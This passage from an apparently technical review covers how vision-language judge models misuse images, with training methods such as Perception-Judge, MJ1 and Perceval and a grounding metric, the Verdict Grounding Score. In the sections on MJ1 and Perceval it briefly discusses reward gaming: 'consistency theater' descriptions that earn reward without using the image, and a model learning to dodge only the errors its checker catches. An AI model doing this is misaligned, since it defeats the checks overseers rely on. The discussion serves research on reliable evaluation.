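| Perception-Judge, trained from Flex-Judge | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

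The test counted more than half of each judge's errors as anchoring, which better image perception alone would not have fixed. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because a judge can answer the direct question correctly by guessing. Suppose a judge gets 20 pairs wrong because it can't make out the image, and each direct question has two plausible answers. It will guess about 10 of the answers correctly, and the test will count those 10 errors as anchoring.

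Park and colleagues conclude that judges reliably reject an answer with a false description only when its reasoning is also bad. The results support this, but some of the gap would appear even in a judge that uses the image as well as it can, because an answer with two faults gives it two chances to notice a problem. For example, if a judge notices a false description 70% of the time and bad reasoning 50% of the time, independently, it will notice at least one of them 85% of the time. It is more worrying that these judges were fooled by a quarter to a third of the answers whose only fault was a false description.

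Larger judges have this problem too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) altered the question, the image or the answer in more than 1,800 samples and found that 26 models, used as judges, systematically neglected some of their inputs. Park and colleagues change the answer but not the image, while *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) measures grounding by changing the image.

### Training on three answers in a known order

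Park and colleagues used the same kind of alteration to make training data. They started from an existing set of preference pairs and had a strong model such as GPT-5 confirm that the preferred answer was correct. The model then listed three to six visual details that mattered for the question, such as a count or a colour. It rewrote the answer twice, once with false details and once with both false details and bad reasoning, keeping the format and length similar. Both rewrites had to end in a wrong final answer. This gave about 3,000 sets of three answers without any new human labels.

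The judge scores all three answers at once, and GRPO rewards it for putting them in the right order: correct, then falsely described, then doubly wrong. The reward is

reward = 1 − (distance from the right order) / 3

and it is zero if the output has the wrong format. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer 6, the falsely described one 8 and the doubly wrong one 3. Swapping the top two would put them in the right order, so the distance is 1 and the reward is 2/3. If the judge gives them 4, 8 and 6, the correct answer is last. Moving it to the top takes two swaps of neighbours, so the reward is 1/3. The reverse of the right order takes three swaps and gets nothing.

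Park and colleagues call this an edit distance, after the Levenshtein distance between two strings, but the rewards they list are based on the number of swaps. The ordinary Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. With three items, it is 2 for every wrong order, so all wrong orders would have received the same reward, 1/3.

A judge can earn most of this reward without using the image. If it detects bad reasoning, it can always rank the doubly wrong answer last and guess the order of the other two, for an average reward of (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. GRPO can still train it to use the image by favouring evaluations that rank the correct answer first, though lucky guesses get the same credit.

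The training did help with false descriptions. Compared with Flex-Judge, Perception-Judge made 46% fewer anchoring errors and 29% fewer misreading errors. The larger drop in anchoring errors is roughly what one would expect, since a few thousand examples can more easily teach a judge to use the information it extracts from an image than to extract it more accurately. However, Park and colleagues altered the test answers in the same way as the training answers, so Perception-Judge may partly have learned to spot that kind of rewriting.

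Its agreement with people improved less. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgments also used to evaluate LLaVA-Critic, the 7B judge's correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. Its preference accuracy, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%, still below LLaVA-Critic-7B's 68.9%. The preference accuracy of a 4B version built on the newer Qwen3-VL rose from 66.3% to 69.1%.

Park and colleagues describe the 7B judge's correlation as comparable to GPT-4o's 0.439, which is the plain mean over the benchmark's 14 tasks. Averaged the same way, the 7B judge's correlation is about 0.30 before training and 0.35 after, so it improves but remains well below GPT-4o's.

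They also trained Flex-Judge in three ways, with 10,000 samples each:

| Training data and reward | Correlation with people | Preference accuracy, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Altered answers, compared in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Altered answers, ranked in threes | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference pairs gave about two-thirds of the gain in each column. The altered answers added almost nothing when the judge compared them in pairs, and ranking them in threes added a little more. The altered answers therefore probably help most with catching false descriptions, which are only some of the faults people care about. This can't be confirmed, because Park and colleagues give no result on the altered-answer test for the judge trained on ordinary pairs.

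### MJ1: describe the images, then check the answers

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, try to prevent anchoring by making the judge work in a fixed order. Given a prompt and two answers, either of which may contain images, MJ1 goes through five stages:

1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It splits each answer into claims that it can check.
3. It checks each claim against its own description.
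4. It compares the answers on criteria that suit the task, such as how well an edit preserves the original image.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

For the Nobel Prize answer, the description would contain 8 and 1 and the claims would be 7 and 3, so both claims would fail the check. Flex-Judge wrote the same correct numbers but never compared them with the answer's.

The images are described first because models seem to use an image less as they write more text. A model produces each new token using attention, a set of weights over all the tokens so far. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the weight on the image falls as the text grows, so a score at the end of a long critique may depend mostly on the critique. Some of this decline happens because more tokens share the weight. If a model spread its attention evenly, an image of 1,000 tokens would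 get 77% of it after 300 tokens of text but only 33% after 2,000.

In one cited study, models invented objects in long captions but correctly denied that those objects were there when asked directly. This closely resembles anchoring, except that the misleading text is the model's own.

Kumar and colleagues did not measure attention in MJ1, and some of their other evidence concerns a network's layers rather than the length of its output. One study found that a model can drop half of its image tokens after the second layer with almost no loss. This suggests that the network takes in the image early, but it is little help in deciding when a critique should describe the image. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses, as the image quality experiments showed.

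Describing the images first is also limited because MJ1 already has both answers in its input when it starts writing, so a false claim in either answer can still influence the description. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, an answer gave Russia 8.2 hospital beds per 1,000 people, and the judge "confirmed" the figure from a chart in which Perception-Judge found no bar for Russia. Describing the images in a separate step, before the judge sees any answer, would avoid this.

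Even without training, the five-stage instruction made Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B somewhat more accurate than open-ended reasoning did. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 editing pairs from MMRB2, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs, though the second gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on about 70,000 samples, first by imitating example reasoning and then with GRPO, using rewards for format, the correct choice and consistency. For the consistency reward, the trainers wait until MJ1 has written an evaluation, then swap the two answers and exchange their labels in the description, claims and checks. MJ1 rewrites only the last two stages and gets the reward if it still picks the same answer. Before this, it had picked the first answer about twice as often as the second.

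| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, before training | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

These MMRB2 results are impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. MJ1 clearly leads Gemini 3 Pro on generated images and edits but trails it on the other two tasks. Its average lead of 0.7 points could be due to chance. It is unclear how much the five stages contributed, because Kumar and colleagues did not train the same model on the same data with ordinary reasoning. The instruction alone added 2 to 4 points, while the whole method added 18.5.

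### Perceval: checking one claim at a time

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Perceval, which checks a model's reasoning about an image rather than judging preferences. Perceval picks out the claims about what the image shows, compares each with the image, and returns the exact passages that are false.

To train Perceval, Min and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions that mostly involve finding small objects in large pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the false passages in the answers, and Perceval learned to reproduce the marks. They then used Perceval during GRPO to train models that answer questions about images.

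This is another response to the credit-assignment problem that DeScore's developers raised. If A is the advantage of the whole answer, tokens in a passage that Perceval marks as false get

new advantage = A − 0.1 × |A|

In the earlier GRPO example, correct answers had an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. With the penalty, a false passage gets +1.16 in a correct answer and −0.85 in a wrong one. The penalty is mild, so training still makes a false passage in a correct answer more probable, by slightly less than before.

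A stronger penalty worked worse. With a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 3B model scored below plain GRPO on three of four tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to Perceval marking whole passages, which penalises harmless words along with the false ones.

On V*, a test of finding small objects, the 3B model scored 83.3% with the mild penalty, up from 80.1% with plain GRPO, and the 7B model scored 86.4%, up from 84.3%. V* has only 191 questions, so these gains amount to six and four questions. Both models also gained about 3 points on MathVision, although Min and colleagues did not use Perceval on the mathematics problems in training. A few other scores fell slightly.

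Perceval can also correct an answer while a model is writing it. When Perceval finds a false passage, the model deletes everything from that point and continues from there. With up to 16 corrections, the 3B model reached 89.5% on V*, while a majority vote over 16 complete answers reached 85.9%. The same procedure could check a judge's critique before the judge reaches a verdict, though Min and colleagues did not try this.

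These results all measure the models that Perceval helped train, so they are only indirect evidence that its marks are right. During training, the share of answers in which Perceval found a false passage fell and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not learning to fool Perceval, since the share would otherwise have kept falling. But the share might also level off if the model learned to avoid the mistakes that Perceval catches easily and kept making the ones it misses.

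### When the first description is wrong

MJ1 checks the answers against its own written description of the image. If an image shows three apples and MJ1 writes that there are four, an answer that correctly counts three fails the check and one that counts four passes. The checks can look careful even though they rest on a miscount. MJ1 still has the image in its input and could detect the mistake later, but the untrained models in the image quality experiments mostly followed the text when it disagreed with the image.

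The consistency reward doesn't prevent this. When the trainers swap the answers, they keep the description and only exchange its labels, so the miscount moves with its answer. The preference then flips as it should, and MJ1 gets the reward. Only the reward for the correct choice discourages a false description, and only when it leads to the wrong choice. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle get high rewards through "consistency theater", writing descriptions that fit together but don't depend on the image.

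Kumar and colleagues also tested the untrained model with the wrong images. The model was most consistent when given the real images, less so with a blank grey square, and least so with images from other samples. Correctness fell close to guessing in both altered conditions. They suggest that when the model was given an image from another sample, it described that scene accurately, and the description then clashed with the answers' claims.

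Park and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much describing the image first could help. Flex-Judge got 23.5% of the pairs wrong, 9.4% through misreading and 14.1% through anchoring. If a description made it use everything it could see, the anchoring errors would disappear and only the 9.4% from misreading would remain. Some new errors might also appear, on pairs where the judge misreads the image but currently picks the right answer from other clues.

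Perception-Judge still makes such mistakes. In one example, the question is at what angle a man is holding a plate. The answer given, 90 degrees, got a human rating of 1. Perception-Judge called it "quite accurate" and repeated the answer's claims about the lines of the plate as its own observations. Park and colleagues attribute cases like this to current models' limited ability to interpret three-dimensional scenes, which their training doesn't address.

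Perceval is less vulnerable to a bad first description because it checks each claim against the image, so one misreading need not affect the next check. But Min and colleagues built both Perceval and the models it corrects from Qwen2.5-VL, in matching sizes, so it probably misses many of the same details. Having the same judge describe an image several times may not help much, since judges on MMRB2 mostly repeated their mistakes. A description from a different model or a closer look at part of the input would be more likely to catch these mistakes. VR-Thinker, for example, fetches more frames of a video.

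Describing first may also matter less as models improve. *D&A* (2026), which separates description from assessment when judging robots' work, found the largest gains with smaller models. On one of its benchmarks, the method did no better with Gemini 4 Argon than asking directly for a score.

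## The Verdict Grounding Score: does the verdict follow the image?

A judge can reach a respectable preference accuracy while barely using the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) had six judges compare the answers in VL-RewardBench with and without the image. The image raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 4.0 points, and GPT-4o went from 57.9% to 61.1%. The judges tended to pick whichever answer gave more detail, even when the detail was false.

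That small gain doesn't show how many verdicts the image changed, because the image may have corrected some and made almost as many others wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore look at individual verdicts in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (October 2026).

### Changing the image and keeping the text

Suppose a photo shows three apples and an answer says there are four. A judge should reject the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban then edit the image to make the claim true, in this case by adding an apple. A judge that uses the image should now accept the same answer.

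Verdicts sometimes change for no good reason, so the test needs a control. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) gave thirteen judges sentences to label from the text alone. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a misleading picture changed 19.4%. The judges reacted more to the presence of a picture than to its content.

The control here is a re-encoded copy of the original image, with the same content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

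VGS = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, and so does one that is always wrong, because in both cases the verdict flips every time. The score therefore measures whether the judge uses the image, not how accurate it is.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A judge that never noticed the fourth apple will repeat its old verdict, just like a judge that never looked. To make this precise, Khanbayov and Kurban assume that the verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading of one detail agrees with the answer's claim. They also assume that any randomness in the judge is the same for both images. If the reading doesn't change, the verdict can't change either, so

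VGS ≤ share of edits that change the judge's reading

In an invented example, a judge's verdict flips on 40 of 100 edits and never on the re-encoded copies, so its VGS is 0.40. When asked directly what each image shows, the judge changes its answer on only 50 of the edits. Its verdict therefore followed its reading of the image in at most 40 of those 50 cases, or 80%. The true share could be lower because some of the 40 flips may have had other causes.

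Now suppose another judge also scores 0.40, but its reading of the image changed on 95 edits. Its verdict followed its reading on at most 42% of those edits. This judge needs to base its verdicts on its readings, whereas the judge whose reading changed on 50 edits mainly needs to perceive images more accurately.

In the theorem, "reading" means the value that the verdict relies on. A judge that recognises the fourth apple but still relies on "three" has not changed its reading in this sense. The limit therefore holds for both failures and can't be used to distinguish them, though a direct question, as in the example, can help.

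### Estimating what the judge missed

Khanbayov and Kurban also show how to estimate the missed edits without asking the judge what it sees. They give it the unedited image and have it score both the correct answer and the altered one. The detection rate is how often the correct answer gets the higher score. Their result needs two more assumptions:

- The false value is as plausible as the true one, and the judge scores both answers by the same rule, so only the image can separate them.
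- The judge never misreads the original image as showing exactly the false value.

Let p₁ be how often the judge reads the original image correctly and p₂ how often it reads the edited one correctly. On the original image, the correct answer gets the higher score exactly when the judge reads the image correctly, so the detection rate equals p₁. The judge starts by rejecting the altered answer, and its verdict flips exactly when it reads the edited image correctly, so the flip rate equals p₂. Subtracting gives

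p₁ − p₂ = detection rate − VGS − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

On the charts in the ChartQA dataset, LLaVA-OneVision had a detection rate of 0.65, a VGS of 0.21 and a re-encoding rate of 0.03. Subtracting the last two from the first leaves 0.41. By this estimate, the verdict was based on a correct reading for 65 of the 100 original charts but only 24 of the edited ones.

If editing doesn't make the detail easier to read, p₂ is at most p₁ and the VGS can't exceed the detection rate. The score can then understate how grounded a judge is, but not overstate it. A judge that ignores the image should prefer the correct answer at most half the time. So if a judge has a low VGS but a detection rate above 0.5, the low score is a false alarm, because the judge does use the image.

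The assumption about misreadings fails when a detail has only two possible values, because any mistake then produces the false one. Two of the four datasets in the experiments have details of this kind.

### Nine judges and four kinds of image

The test used 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 items from HallusionBench (a test of illusions and hallucination), 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. The edits changed a bar's value on the ChartQA charts and highlighted a different US state on the maps. People checked 50 edits from each of the two larger sets and found them all valid. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped a fifth dataset, of everyday photographs, because only 70% of its edits passed human review. In about half of the failures they examined, the recolouring was too faint for people to notice.

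The table covers ChartQA, the only large set that isn't limited to two-valued details. The last column is the flip rate divided by the detection rate, calculated from the published figures. It estimates how well the verdicts followed the edits after allowing for what the judge could read in the original.

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate | Followed, allowing for perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 85% |
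| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 104% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 60% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.05 | 0.51 | 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeds 100% because its estimated p₂ is slightly higher than its p₁, a difference within sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision have very different raw scores but nearly the same adjusted scores, although Claude's is based on only 8 flips. Across the two larger sets, the median judge followed 54% of the edits whose detail it could otherwise read.

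The VGS was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. Khanbayov and Kurban had noticed this pattern before they derived the theorem, so they wrote down the same prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets.

### How many judges changed category

An auditor who rejected any judge with a VGS below 0.20 would do so in 11 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset that Khanbayov and Kurban count. Six of those rejections count as false alarms because the detection rate is above 0.5. The six involve four judges: LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3, Llama-3.2-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

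Several of the six are borderline. Llama-3.2-Vision's detection rate on ChartQA was 0.51, which could easily be chance with only 100 charts. On HallusionBench, LLaVA-OneVision reached 0.56 and InternVL3 0.58, but one judge reached 0.60 there without seeing the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.71 on HallusionBench is much better evidence.

Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false answer on the 22 maps but still had a VGS of 0. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the pass mark, so the zero partly reflects how the test converts scores to verdicts. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked four open judges directly about the images, they found that one of their assumptions failed on the maps. On the MathVista charts, some judges also scored correct "yes" answers far above equally correct "no" answers.

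In another experiment, larger changes to a bar flipped more verdicts for only one of the four judges tested, and the rise was tiny. This weakens the idea that edits go unnoticed because they are hard to see, since larger changes should be easier to see.

A low score also doesn't mean that a judge will choose badly. When the judges picked the best of several answers about each chart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one with a false visual claim least often, 11% of the time, despite its VGS of 0.04. Llama-3.2-Vision did so 71% of the time. Neither the VGS nor the detection rate reliably predicted these choices.

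### Not seeing and not using

A model can hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. Some answered "yellow". A simple classifier could read the true colour from the models' internal states almost equally well whether they answered correctly or not. The models that answered "yellow" had encoded the image but relied on what they had learned about bananas.

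Different failures also respond to different remedies. In *See, Think, Use* (2026), Ding, Qi and colleagues asked a model to draw boxes around the relevant objects, then checked whether its answer changed on those pairs of images where its boxes had changed. This makes the same correction as the invented example above. They also tried several remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B:

- On small objects in large pictures, giving the model more image tokens raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, while written reasoning left it at 58.1%.
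- On geometry problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, while more image tokens raised it only to 56.2%.
- On animals edited to have an extra leg, accuracy was 4.2% and neither remedy got it above 10%. Putting the model's own boxes before the question helped when the boxes were right.

These tests measure answers to questions, but Zou and colleagues often saw judges make the anchoring errors that Park and colleagues measured. They had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference, and compare the answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 61.1% to 67.0%. A judge has to see an error to correct it, and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B gained only 2.6 points. Having GPT-4o write a general caption first instead lowered its accuracy to 59.4%, probably because a caption can leave out the detail that an answer gets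 wrong.

### What this means for training

Rewarding correct verdicts may not teach a judge to use the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on geometry questions, with every training image replaced by a blank grey one. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model still achieved 52% of the gain it got from training on real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model achieved 78%.

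They then trained the 7B model on charts of labelled points, with questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each chart was paired with another that had the same question but usually a different answer, so the model could not earn the reward from the text alone. Accuracy on new, more crowded charts rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images gave essentially none of this gain. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the model had learned to make better use of the information the encoder already supplied.

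A judge could train on similar pairs, each with one answer, an image that makes it right and an image that makes it wrong. Su and colleagues' added training pairs instead keep the image and change the prompt. Training on the image pairs suits a judge that detects the edit but doesn't use it in its verdict. If the judge can't detect the edit, its sampled verdicts will tend to be the same, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Such a judge needs sharper input, a better image encoder or training in perception before a reward for changing its verdict can help.

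### Do the results apply to judges that write first?

Khanbayov and Kurban tested no judges in a reasoning mode, and list MJ1 among the judges they did not test. They propose running the same judge with reasoning on and off. If reasoning improves p₂ but not p₁, the judge had been failing to use what it perceived in the edited image, and if it improves neither, the problem is perception.

The nearest evidence comes from *MM-JudgeBias*, which includes six models tested as judges both with and without reasoning. Replacing the image with a black one should lower a judge's scores, and reasoning made five of the six lower them more. With an unrelated image, reasoning helped only two models and made four less sensitive to the change, most clearly the two Qwen3-VL models. Reasoning seems to help a judge notice that the image is missing, but it doesn't reliably help the judge notice that the image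 contradicts the answer.

Long reasoning can also make a model stick to its first reading of an image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about an image, swapped it for a similar one with a different answer, and added a sentence, written as if by the model, about checking the image again. Accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 17.9 for the ordinary version. When the user asked the model to look again instead, the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, close to the 88.8% it scored without a swap. A judge that has written down a miscount may therefore need a separate request to check it, although Shi and colleagues tested only question answering.
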